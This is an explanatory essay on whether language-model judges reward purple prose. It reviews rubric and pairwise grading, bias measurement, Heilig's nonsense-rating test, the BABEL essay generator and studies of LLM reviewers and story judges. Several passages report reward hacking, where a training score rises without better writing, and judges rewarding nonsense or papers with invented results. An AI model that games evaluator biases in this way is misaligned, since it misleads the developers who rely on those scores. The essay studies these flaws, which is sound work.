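# Do language-model judges reward purple prose?

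## Language-model judges and the meaning of purple prose

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score a text or choose between texts. It is an obvious choice for grading fiction, because a short story has no answer key and human readers are slow. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write stories. They paid two readers $650 to evaluate 60 pieces of writing each, while an LLM judge graded all the thousands of stories in a 48-hour training run for about $60.

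Cheap grades from LLM judges are useful only if they reflect the quality of the writing. LLM judges are suspected of giving higher marks to elaborate diction, dense imagery and showy metaphor than to plainer, better-controlled writing. That would matter a good deal, because their scores help decide which models rank highest for fiction and how new models learn to write.

### How a model grades a story

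The procedure has few moving parts. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the text under evaluation, C is the context around it (mostly the instructions), ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model, and E is whatever evaluation comes out: a number, a choice, a label, a sentence. The grade is just more generated text. One awkward consequence, which Gu and colleagues flag, is that small changes to the wording of the instructions can change the result.

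A rubric score is a grade that the judge gives to one text on listed criteria, without comparing it to another text. Common scales run from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. The POLARIS rubric is an elaborate case. Its prompt casts the model as an expert fiction editor, supplies the writing assignment and one story, forbids guessing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and demands the scores in a fixed format. Six positive dimensions, among them voice, scene realization and thematic richness, add up to at most 100 points (P). Ten negative dimensions, for faults such as over-explanation and overwrought language, can subtract up to 151 (N). An open-ended bonus (B) and penalty (D) are worth up to 8 points each, so

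score = P − N + B − D

and a perfect story earns 108.

A score given on its own has no fixed meaning. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models to write, makes this criticism of grades like "8/10". When Rajendhran and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge on one benchmark, quality scores for the same pieces of writing fell by 15 to 21 points out of 100, though the ranking of the five models hardly changed.

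In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and names the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges agreed with people more closely on comparisons than on scores. But the verdict can depend on which text comes first. Rajendhran and colleagues measured this by running pairs of stories in both orders. When Gemini 3 Flash had given two stories rubric scores within five points of each other, it picked the same winner in both orders only 58% of the time. When the scores were more than 60 points apart, it did so 99% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less consistent, at 31% and 87%. Two passages that differ only in style are likely to be closely matched, which is when order matters most, so any test of which prose style a judge favors has to run both orders.

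### From verdicts to rankings and rewards

Enough pairwise verdicts make a ranking. An Elo rating, a device from competitive chess, is a number computed from the results of many comparisons, such that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 compare stories from a model before and after they trained it. The starting model was set at 1000 by convention, and the trained model came out at 1181. The formula turns that gap into an expected win rate of 73.9%, which is the rate they report. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Rajendhran and colleagues set the weakest model in their table at 800, so a rating of 1181 there would mean something different. The ratings summarise the judge's choices but don't show the reasons for them. In Motwani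 and colleagues' study, people preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time, which is close to the judge's rate.

Developers can use the same kind of verdict to steer training. One way is to train a reward model to predict preferences, then use its scores to train or rank other models. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, s. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, response 1 beats response 2 with probability σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. (The Elo formula is the same curve on a different scale.) In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories with human preferences from Reddit. On a separate test set of human-labelled story pairs, these models matched the human choice 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best off-the-shelf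 LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 50% for random guessing.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train on the LLM judge's score directly, as Rajendhran and colleagues did. The model being trained writes several stories for one prompt, the judge scores each, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write like the stories that scored above the group's average. Repeated many times, this process can turn a slight bias in the judge's scores into a consistent pattern in the model's writing.

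Researchers use the term reward hacking when a score rises without a matching improvement in quality. Motwani and colleagues produced a clear case in fiction with a fixed rubric. The training reward climbed steadily towards its ceiling, while the win rate against the starting model showed no consistent improvement. Rajendhran and colleagues saw a version of the same problem when models they optimised towards their rubric's positive dimensions "produced systematically purple prose". In response, they added overwrought language to the list of faults. However, they give no count, and they did not test whether the judge rewarded the ornament itself or the voice and atmosphere that came with it.

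### What makes prose purple

Ornament is used here as a neutral term for rare or elaborate words, dense imagery and figurative language, whether or not they serve the passage. Purple prose is a term of criticism for writing whose ornament exceeds what the passage needs and draws attention to itself. In the *Ars Poetica*, a verse letter of about 19 BC, the Roman poet Horace complained of poets who open on a weighty theme and then stitch on a purple patch (*purpureus pannus*), such as a gleaming description of Diana's grove, the Rhine or a rainbow. He objected only to the placement of these descriptions, and compared such a poet to a painter who is good at cypress trees but whose client has paid for a shipwreck.

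A modern working definition comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, who asked professional writers to correct machine-written paragraphs. Eight writers from American graduate writing programmes first marked up 200 paragraphs and labelled each fault in their own words. That gave roughly 1,600 edits under 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven categories:

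- cliché
- unnecessary or redundant exposition
- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specificity and detail
- awkward word choice and phrasing
- tense inconsistency

Purple prose came to include labels such as "ornamental", "overwrought" and "mixed metaphor". It is defined as elaborate writing that "disrupts the narrative flow by attracting undue attention to its flamboyant style", which is close to Horace's complaint.

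Eighteen writers then applied the categories to 1,057 paragraphs by three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and made 8,035 edits. In one paragraph, a mother's sobs "emerged from this deep well of unspoken expectations" and left behind "a residue of weary resilience". The writer's replacement begins "She cried." Purple prose was far from the most common fault. Awkward word choice accounted for 28% of the edits, and the four largest categories together accounted for 83%. Purple prose, missing detail and tense errors made up the remaining 17%. But the models had been instructed not to use ornamental language, so the collection contains only the purple prose they wrote despite that instruction.

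The writers also disagreed about the label. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, and Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the overlap in the text these writers marked, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.57, or 0.23 when the category also had to match. One writer marked a phrase about a mystery that "gnawed at me" as purple prose, another marked an overlapping stretch as cliché, and the third didn't mark it.

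Even so, good prose doesn't have to be plain. One of the published human paragraphs in the same study, from a New Yorker story, opens with "The sunset is a red-gold rumpus on the western sky." A rumpus is a noise, usually made by children, so it is a strange word for a sunset. But the passage would be worse without it, because it sets a mood of mischief that continues to the end, where a character follows a crow through unfamiliar streets. The ornament is also restrained, since the next sentence is simply "It has rained."

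Ornate writing and overused writing are different things too, and people run them together constantly. Slop phrases are words and phrases that language models use far more often than human writers do. Chakrabarty and colleagues found "unspoken" in about 15% of the machine-written responses. "Weight of", "sense of" and "mix of" were frequent there as well, and rare or absent in the human paragraphs. A slop score is a count-based measure of how many slop phrases a text contains. Four invented sentences show how the two properties come apart:

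| | Fresh | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Her father's reading glasses were still in the freezer, where he had left them while looking for peas. | Her eyes darted to the door, and a sense of unease grew in the pit of her stomach. |
| **Ornate** | The house held his absence as a bell holds its bronze hum, long after the sexton has gone home to his soup. | A tapestry of unspoken grief hung in the air, heavy with the weight of all they had lost. |

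A slop score flags both sentences on the right and neither on the left. Whether the bell and the sexton are purple depends on the story around them, since they might suit an elegy but not a thriller. Counting phrases can't determine this, which matters for leaderboards that penalize ornate prose, overused phrases, or both.

### Measuring ornament bias

Ornament bias is a judge's tendency to raise its score for ornament that does not improve the text for competent readers. Measuring it takes a matched pair, meaning two versions of a passage that say the same thing and differ only in the feature under test. With J for the judge's score and H for the average score from competent human readers, the bias on one pair is

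(J_ornate − J_plain) − (H_ornate − H_plain)

and the bias of the judge is the average over many pairs.

An invented example shows how to calculate a judge's bias toward purple prose. The plain version is "The rain stopped, and Ana went out into the yard to turn the chairs over." The ornate version is "The rain relinquished its silver dominion, and Ana sallied forth to upend the weeping chairs." Both have fifteen words, so length cannot explain a difference in score. If the judge gives the ornate version 8.0 out of 10 and the plain one 6.5, the difference is +1.5. If human readers give them 5.5 and 6.5, the difference is −1.0. The judge's bias relative to human readers is then 1.5 − (−1.0) = +2.5 points.

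If the readers had also preferred the ornate version by 1.5, the bias would be zero, because a judge isn't wrong to prefer ornament where it improves the writing. A judge that gave both versions 6.5 would still have a bias of +1.0, because the readers scored the ornate version 1.0 lower than the plain one.

The subtraction cancels uniform harshness, since a judge that scores everything two points low has the same bias as before. It does not cancel differences in how widely graders spread their marks. Chakrabarty and colleagues corrected for both. One of their writers gave a median score of 7 out of 10 and another a median of 2, so they standardised each writer's scores (subtracting that writer's mean and dividing by the standard deviation) before comparing them. The same step makes sense before comparing a judge with a panel of readers.

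With pairwise comparisons, bias is the difference between two percentages. If a judge picks the ornate version in 70 pairs out of 100 and readers pick it in 40, the bias is 30 percentage points. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for five features of chatbot answers, of which jargon is the closest to ornate prose. In its example of jargon, one answer says that exercise helps "maintain healthy blood pressure" and the other that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The paper reports how often models and people each favour the altered version (the skew rate) and how often the model disagrees with the human majority on a given pair, in either direction (miscalibration). Either measure can be misleading on its own. For example, a judge and a panel of readers could each choose the ornate version half the time, but on opposite halves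 of the set, and so show no average bias while disagreeing on every pair.

The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs testing jargon and, according to the paper, favoured jargon far more often than people did. This suggests that language-model judges may also reward purple prose, but the pairs were answers to ordinary questions, and a preference for technical terms in advice about blood pressure may not carry over to metaphor in a story.

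Good pairs are hard to make. A model that rewrites a sentence to be more ornate may also add a detail, shift the tone or introduce a slop phrase, and the judge may be responding to any of these changes. *RATE* (2024), the method behind the pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, addresses this by rewriting twice. To test ornament, a researcher would have a model make a passage ornate, then make the ornate version plain, and would compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Any general effects of rewriting would then apply to both versions. The method would not remove side effects specific to making text ornate, such as extra length.

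The measured bias also depends on the readers. Suppose a second panel scores the two sentences about Ana at 7.5 for the ornate version and 6.5 for the plain one. The judge's bias falls from +2.5 to +0.5, even though its own scores haven't changed. Real readers do disagree like this. Rajendhran and colleagues used two native English speakers with experience in copyediting or freelance writing, and their overall scores for the same piece differed by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale. They agreed most about whether a piece had fulfilled its prompt and less about matters of style such as atmosphere. One reader gave a mock-Arthurian quest about washing dishes a 5 and called it excellent, while the other gave it a 2 and objected that the metaphors often did not match the action.

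The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* argues that most work on human preferences only predicts mass popularity, and that ordinary raters tend to like the standard output of tuned models. If that is right, the same judge scores could agree well with casual readers' ratings but look badly biased when compared with editors' ratings. A measure of ornament bias therefore means little without knowing who the readers were. It also requires many readers, because when two qualified people differ by more than a point out of five, a small panel could make a modest bias appear or disappear by chance.

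## The view that judges reward ornament for its own sake

Qualified readers disagree about ornate prose, so a judge that scores it highly will always agree with some of them. One test that doesn't depend on readers' taste is to keep adding ornament until the text stops making sense, since ornament can't help convey a meaning that isn't there. If the judge's score still rises, the cause must be the ornament itself or something added with it.

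Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT models. His results are the most direct support for the view that LLM judges reward ornament whether or not it improves the text.

### Heilig's nonsense test

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes Heilig's procedure. He started with three deliberately plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." From there, Heilig wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, adding words from categories such as bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate the results out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

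At the far end of the series, the text was almost pure nonsense: "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." It then describes photons whispering prayers. An eschaton is the end of the world, and a cryptographic hash is a string of characters computed from data, so it's unclear how anything could bleed through one. The models rated this text highly, and Heilig found that they consistently rated nonsense above plainer text. Length probably doesn't explain this, since the base text has 14 words and the nonsense has 17.

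Nonsense is a useful test case because it lets a researcher estimate a minimum for the ornament bias. If readers like the nonsense no better than the base text, the bias is at least as large as the rise in the judge's score. On that assumption, a judge that gives the base text 4 and the nonsense 8 has a bias of at least 4 points. The researcher can calculate this minimum without recruiting a panel or deciding how much ornament is too much.

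That argument assumes that readers don't prefer the nonsense, which is probably true but less certain than it looks. The base text is three flat sentences, which a reader might give a 2 for literary quality, and someone who enjoys experimental poetry might give the nonsense about photons a 4. Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, told AFP he doubted that people are so different from the models. "Literary quality" is also ambiguous, since it can mean how good a text is or how much it resembles what people call literature. The line about the eschaton resembles a certain kind of modernist poem, and a judge could be scoring that resemblance rather than how good the line is. Asking which text an editor should publish would remove some of that ambiguity.

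For the study of fiction, the intermediate versions matter more than the extreme one, because few people submit stories about bleeding hashes. A version that keeps the man, the rain and the camera but adds a neon haze and an aching jaw is much closer to the purple prose that a leaderboard might have to grade. If the score rose with each addition while the events stayed the same, that would suggest that the models reward ornament in general. If it jumped only when one category was added, the models might favor film noir rather than ornament in general. The Star gives no sample sizes or scores, so we can't tell how the score changed with each addition or how large the effect was. Heilig's research had not yet gone through peer review.

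Even without the numbers, some of his findings are informative. For example, the effect remained when he turned on the models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. One would hope that trying to work out what a sentence means would help a judge notice when it means nothing. This may not have happened because working out a meaning is similar to inventing one. A model that tries to interpret "eschaton pooling in existential void" can easily produce a paragraph about surveillance and the end of privacy, then grade that paragraph rather than the original phrase. This is speculation, but one could test it by running the judge several times on the same nonsense sentence and comparing its stated interpretations. If the interpretation changes every time while the score stays high, the judge is supplying the meaning.

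The effect also lasted across releases. Heilig tested models from GPT-5 (August 2025) through to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognise them. His post, or discussion of it, may also have entered the training data. Either way, those phrases no longer make a fair test. Anyone repeating the experiment needs new nonsense each time, because a model can recognise a known test sentence and still rate an unfamiliar one highly.

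Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The nonsense changed the models' responses, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. A judge that rewarded ornament for its own sake should have moved in one direction, so the result supports the view less than it may seem to. The experiment shows that irrelevant decoration can disturb a model's judgment, which is worrying for anyone who relies on that judgment, but it doesn't show that the models prefer decoration. The clear evidence of a preference comes from the ratings of literary quality.

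### How a small preference could spread

Heilig's larger concern is that a judge's taste can affect later models as well as scores. Developers increasingly use models to evaluate other models' work, so an effect like this can pass from one version to the next, and he says he found this in his testing.

A toy calculation shows how quickly it could happen. Suppose that 10% of the stories a model writes are ornate, and that readers have no preference either way. A judge compares random pairs of stories. When one is ornate and the other plain, it picks the ornate one 60% of the time. The developer then trains the model so that its next batch of stories has the same mix of styles as the winners. If p is the share of ornate stories and w is the rate at which they win mixed pairs, the new share is

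p′ = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

If the judge's preference, w, stays at 0.6, one round raises the share from 10% to 11.8%, a change that would be hard to notice. The share reaches 43% after ten rounds and is more than half after twelve.

This calculation leaves out two things that can limit ornament in real training. Developers usually restrict how far a model can drift from its starting point, and a judge that rewards a little ornament might lower a story's score once the ornament becomes absurd. Heilig's result casts doubt on the second limit, because his judges still gave high marks to text that had stopped making sense. Models do drift this way in practice. Rajendhran and colleagues got purple prose when they trained on the positive half of their rubric, and the maintainer of one creative writing leaderboard has acknowledged that LLM judges have a bias of this kind.

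Training that produces purple prose is only indirect evidence about the judge. A rubric that lists atmosphere and thematic richness as criteria nearly requires ornament, so a judge that rewards it may just be following instructions. Heilig's prompt was much less specific, so his result is harder to attribute to the rubric.

### The precedent of automated essay scoring

Essay-grading software rewarded big words long before LLMs existed. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, and students from MIT and Harvard built BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator. Given up to three keywords, BABEL produces an essay with grammatical sentences, impressive vocabulary and no argument.

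Steve Kolowich described a demonstration in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that year. Perelman entered the word "privacy" and got an essay that began "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." He submitted it to MY Access!, a commercial product that scores student writing. It got 5.4 out of 6, with "advanced" ratings for focus and meaning as well as for language use and style.

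It's easy to see how this could happen, because essay scorers of that generation were fairly simple. In outline, they computed a set of measurements from the text, f₁, f₂ and so on, and combined them with weights:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Developers chose weights that made the scores match human graders' marks on a sample of real essays. Yigal Attali and Jill Burstein wrote in 2006 that e-rater, the scorer from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), measured features including average word length and the rarity of the vocabulary. These are reasonable features to measure in real essays, because students who know rare words also tend to organise their essays better. BABEL's essays have the rare words without the organisation, and the weights do not account for the difference.

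The same thing could plausibly have happened to LLMs. Much of the prose that critics praise as beautiful is more figurative than ordinary prose, and a model trained on both the prose and the praise could learn to associate dense imagery with high marks. That association would often hold for books that people publish and review, but it fails for ornate nonsense.

The BABEL case shows that a scorer can agree well with human graders on ordinary texts and still reward gibberish, because fancy words and good writing occur together in ordinary texts. High agreement with human readers on a benchmark therefore doesn't by itself rule out ornament bias. BABEL doesn't show that LLM judges make the same mistake, and they ought to do better, since an LLM is sensitive to word order, context and sense in ways that a weighted sum of word lengths is not.

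In 2018, Aoife Cahill and colleagues at ETS published a method for detecting BABEL essays. This is useful if students might submit them, but filtering out one generator's essays doesn't change how much weight the scoring system gives to long and rare words. Similarly, a model that recognises Heilig's test phrases as an experiment could still reward ornament in other text.

### Reviewers of scientific papers

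There is also evidence that modern judges favour a certain surface style in peer review, where style should count for much less. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated how a conference chooses papers. They took 100 human-written papers, ten on each of ten topics, that had been submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. An automated system then produced competing papers from the keywords of the human ones, using DeepSeek-R1 to come up with the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 to write the papers.

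Another system, also running on DeepSeek-R1, simulated the peer review. Three simulated reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, read a rebuttal from a simulated author and revised their scores. A simulated area chair then added a summary and a rating. Papers with an average of at least 6 were accepted, and the rest were revised and resubmitted, for up to six rounds.

When Li and colleagues compared papers with the same keywords, the machine-written paper won 66% of the time and the human one 26%. Human reviewers did not share this preference. The result is more striking because the machine-written papers contained no real experiments. Running them would have been too slow and too hard for the models, so the system predicted the results and wrote those up. A reviewer should object to this, but one who saw only the paper may have had no way to find out.

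The reviewing system did a passable job on human writing. On a separate set of 100 papers, all by people, its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with those of human reviewers, and it correctly predicted the accept or reject decision 73.7% of the time. It went wrong when machine writing entered the pool. This is close to the BABEL pattern, and it suggests that a judge validated on human texts may still be unreliable for ranking models.

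Li and colleagues attribute the preference partly to what they call a linguistic feature bias. The machine-written papers were more concise and had more complex language and a more diverse vocabulary, and papers with those features tended to get inflated scores. The other cause they name has little to do with style. The reviewers persistently gave low scores to papers containing critical statements, such as discussions of risk or fairness.

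This evidence supports the general point that an LLM judge can respond to the surface of a text when it is supposed to be assessing something else. It also shows that varied and complex vocabulary can accompany higher scores, which is relevant to fiction because elaborate diction in a story is also varied and complex. Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models favour jargon is consistent with this.

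A paper about diffusion models has hardly any metaphor or imagery, so scores for such papers are little evidence of whether judges reward either. Conciseness also fits the view poorly, because purple prose is rarely concise and a judge that favours conciseness in a paper could well favour it in a story. Two papers that share keywords still have different ideas, methods and (invented) results, and these or other differences could explain the association between vocabulary and score.

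Low-scoring papers got higher scores after the system rewrote them in line with the reviewers' comments, whether a person or a machine had written the original. Human evaluators also found that the revisions had improved the papers, so at least part of what the judge rewarded was real quality rather than machine polish. A higher score for machine-edited text therefore doesn't necessarily show bias.

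### Do judges just like machine prose?

The main objection to this view is that the judges may favor text that reads as though a language model wrote it, rather than ornament itself. Models often write ornately, so a judge with that preference would often give ornate stories high marks, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a preference for ornament. *LLM-REVal* can't separate the two preferences, because the style that scored well was by definition the style of the machine-written papers.

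The best evidence from fiction for this rival explanation is in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), by Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi. They combined 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of short fiction from Reddit, with 100 stories by five language models. Human readers and an LLM judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. Neither the readers nor the judge had any information about who wrote each story.

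The readers rated the human and machine stories similarly. For creativity, they gave the human stories 3.16 and the machine stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. Only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, differed by a statistically significant amount, and both favoured the machine stories. The LLM judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities, and gave all 100 of them a perfect 5 for creativity, originality, fluency, effectiveness, elaboration and value.

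A perfect score for a hundred stories in a row is a strange way to grade, and it means that the judge couldn't tell a good machine-written story from a bad one on those qualities. It also makes the size of the bias hard to read. Subtracting the readers' gap from the judge's gap, in the same way as for ornament bias, gives a mixed picture. A positive gap in this table means a higher average for the machine stories:

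| Quality | Readers' gap | Judge's gap | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 | +0.55 |
| Flexibility | +0.19 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 | +0.38 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 | +0.26 |
| Value | +0.18 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| Creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.23 |

Across the eleven qualities, the machine stories score about a quarter of a point higher on average. There is no difference for creativity, and the human stories score higher for elaboration. But the judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity and 4.86 for elaboration, which left the machine stories almost no room to score higher. A stricter judge, or one that had to choose between two stories, might have shown a much larger preference, so the consistent direction of the scores is better evidence than their size.

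Stories from five different models all reached the top of the scale, so a model recognising its own work can't alone explain the scores. They could reflect a preference for polish. Stories that people post on Reddit have typos and clumsy sentences that machine stories mostly lack. The fluency gap between human and machine stories was three times as large in the judge's scores as in readers' scores, which would fit a judge that is fussier than people about small errors.

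Tutone and colleagues also looked at perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. For a text of N tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model assigned to each token after seeing the ones before it. A text that the model could have guessed has low perplexity. When they computed perplexity with the same model that did the judging, the judge's scores fell as perplexity rose, on all eleven qualities. The relationship was moderate for originality and novelty and weak for surprise and creativity. It's an odd result on its face, since the stories that the model found least predictable got lower marks for novelty.

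A preference for machine prose would produce roughly this pattern, because model-written text tends to be predictable to models. But the pattern doesn't prove that preference. If machine stories are more predictable and also get higher marks for some other reason, such as clean grammar, a mixed set of stories will show the same correlation. Human readers' scores also tended to fall as perplexity rose, though only weakly (the strongest correlation was −0.23, for effectiveness), so some liking for the familiar is normal.

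Other results from the study fit the ornament view better. The judge's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with its ratings for elaboration, and not at all with its ratings for surprise. Readers associated creativity more with novelty, originality, surprise and value. So the judge seems to equate creativity with elaboration. But elaboration here means detail and development, and a story can have plenty of both in plain words.

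Heilig's nonsense is evidence against the simplest form of the rival explanation, that judges favour text that is predictable to them. If that were so, a sentence in which Götterdämmerung haemorrhages through a hash should do badly, but it did well. BABEL is a similar case, because it fooled a scorer in 2014 with prose that was not shaped by the habits of LLMs. The explanation could still be right, because predictability depends on the model. Hums, voids and whispers sound a good deal like the fiction that chatbots write, and Heilig's sentences may be more predictable to a GPT model than to a person. Measuring their perplexity under the models that graded them would do much to settle this.

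### A design that separates the two causes

A researcher has to vary ornament and machine style independently to tell which one a judge rewards. The four invented sentences in the earlier table of plain and ornate, fresh and stock writing do this on a small scale. A judge that rewards machine style should prefer both stock sentences, and one that rewards ornament should prefer both ornate sentences.

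In a full experiment, writers and models would each produce a plain and an ornate version of the same scenes, with the same events and about the same length. The judge's score for a version could then be modelled as

score = a + b·M + c·O + d·M·O

where M is 1 for a machine-like version and 0 otherwise, and O is 1 for an ornate version and 0 otherwise. The effect of machine-like style is b, the effect of ornament is c, and d picks up any extra effect of having both. Suppose the average scores out of 10 came out like this:

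| | Not machine-like | Machine-like |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Plain** | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| **Ornate** | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Machine-like style adds 1.5 points here and ornament adds 0.5, with nothing extra for the combination. A researcher who compared only ornate machine stories with plain human ones would have seen a gap of 2 points and might have attributed all of it to ornament. If instead ornament raised the score only in the machine-like column, the judge would favor only the kind of purple prose it writes itself. That would be a problem for a leaderboard but not for a human author with a florid style.

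M describes the style of a text, not its author. The judge in a blind test sees only the text, and people can, and increasingly do, write like chatbots. So a researcher should check each version with a measure such as perplexity or a slop score, rather than assume that everything a person wrote belongs in the left column.

Rewriting every passage twice, as in *RATE*, partly separates the effect of ornament from that of machine authorship. A model writes both of the versions being compared, so machine authorship can't explain a difference between them. But the ornate rewrite may contain more phrases typical of the model than the plain one does, and a judge's preference for it could then come from either the ornament or those phrases. The design therefore needs ornate versions written by people, even though they are the expensive part.

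Heilig's most extreme text was both ornate and meaningless, so a high score could mean that the judge rewards ornament or that it doesn't penalise nonsense. A control text of plain nonsense would help to distinguish these explanations: "The camera walked down the rain. It was streeting. He saw a surveillance man." If a judge scores this below the sensible base text but scores Heilig's ornate nonsense above the base text, the ornament is making up for the lack of meaning. If both kinds of nonsense score well, the judge's failure to penalise nonsense isn't limited to purple prose.

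Human readers would score every version too. Suppose the gap between the judge's preference and the readers' has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across pairs, and the true average bias is 0.5 points. An 80% chance of detecting that bias at the 5% significance level would then require about (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 71 matched pairs. Estimating the extra effect of the combination would take more. Some pairs should also start from competent writing rather than a bare text like Heilig's, so that the judge can reward voice and structure as well as vocabulary. For the same reason, an experiment that degrades canonical passages is a natural complement to his.

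## The view that judges respond to structure and voice more than to fancy words

The main evidence for the view that LLM judges respond mostly to sentence structure and voice, and only slightly to fancy words, is Birger Moëll's *What is Good?* (2026). Moëll found that simplifying the vocabulary of passages from famous novels lowered their scores by less than half a point out of 10. Flattening the author's voice or breaking up the sentences lowered scores roughly six or seven times as much.

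### Five classics, damaged six ways

Moëll, who works in linguistics at Uppsala University, took passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. He rewrote each one by hand in six ways. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, then scored the originals and the rewrites out of 10. He ran the whole test five times on R1 and once on QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. The table gives the average number of points lost:

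| Version | What changed | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vocabulary | Common synonyms replaced sophisticated words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | Metaphors and sensory details came out | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | Sentences became short and uniform | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | Neutral prose replaced the author's manner | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | Sentences became simple or fragmentary | 2.78 | 3.20 |
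| Combined | All of the above | 5.64 | 3.80 |

"Structure" here means the structure of sentences, not of the plot.

Ornament includes metaphor as well as rare words, so the imagery row matters as much as the vocabulary row. The two losses on R1 add up to 0.97 points, about a third of the loss from structure. If R1's high marks for these passages depended mainly on ornament, both losses should have been much larger.

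The QwQ figures need more caution. One evaluation failed, so the voice average covers only four passages. QwQ also deducted more for removing the voice than for removing everything at once, which makes little sense. A single run can easily mislead. In Moëll's first run on R1, simplifying the vocabulary did not lower the score, and making all the changes together lowered it by slightly more than the sum of the separate reductions. Neither result persisted over five runs.

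The losses also varied widely between authors. Woolf's passage lost 5.7 points without its voice, while Orwell's lost 0.4. Fitzgerald's lost 6.2 points from structure and 5.4 from rhythm, but Morrison's, which already opens with short sentences, lost only 0.2 from rhythm. With five passages, one author can account for much of an average. Without Fitzgerald, the average rhythm loss would fall from 1.99 to about 1.1 and the average structure loss from 2.78 to about 1.9. Both would still be well above the vocabulary loss, which was small for every author, so the order of the effects is more reliable than their ratios.

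Scoring each passage five times doesn't solve this problem. Moëll gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.59 for the vocabulary loss, which is about what one gets by treating all 25 scores as independent. But they aren't independent, because there are five scores for each of five passages. The repeated runs show that R1 is fairly consistent, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would score a sixth passage.

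### What the vocabulary test removed

*Beloved* opens with a haunted house, which Morrison calls by its street number: "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." In the vocabulary version this becomes "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger."

Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" makes the prose less precise. Spite involves a wish to hurt someone, often over a grudge, while a mean person may only be stingy. But the edit removes no purple prose, because the original had none. Most ten-year-olds know the word "spiteful", and the strangest thing about the opening, that a house has a temper, is still there after the edit. So the test measures how much R1's score depends on the exact word, not whether R1 rewards showy words.

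The voice version of the same opening reads, "The house at 124 was haunted. It had a malevolent presence." "Malevolent" is a fancier word than any in the original lines, yet this version lost an average of 1.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the version with "mean". A judge that mainly rewarded fancy words should have penalized the "malevolent" version less. This is only one passage, but it suggests that an impressive word doesn't make up for flat prose.

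A separate part of the study points the same way. Moëll had R1 grade 30 texts from six sources, ranging from literary fiction to posts on the forum 4chan, and measured how hard each was to read. One of his measures was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

News writing scored highest on the readability formula, at 12.2, while literary prose averaged 7.2. Yet R1 gave news about 6 out of 10 and most of the literary passages 9 or 10. It evidently doesn't reward long words and long sentences in every kind of text, as the essay scorers that BABEL fooled seem to have done. However, the formula counts syllables and can't detect imagery, and a report about interest rates has long words but hardly any metaphors. The result is therefore evidence that R1 doesn't favor difficult text,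 but it is weak evidence about purple prose.

### Famous texts and other problems

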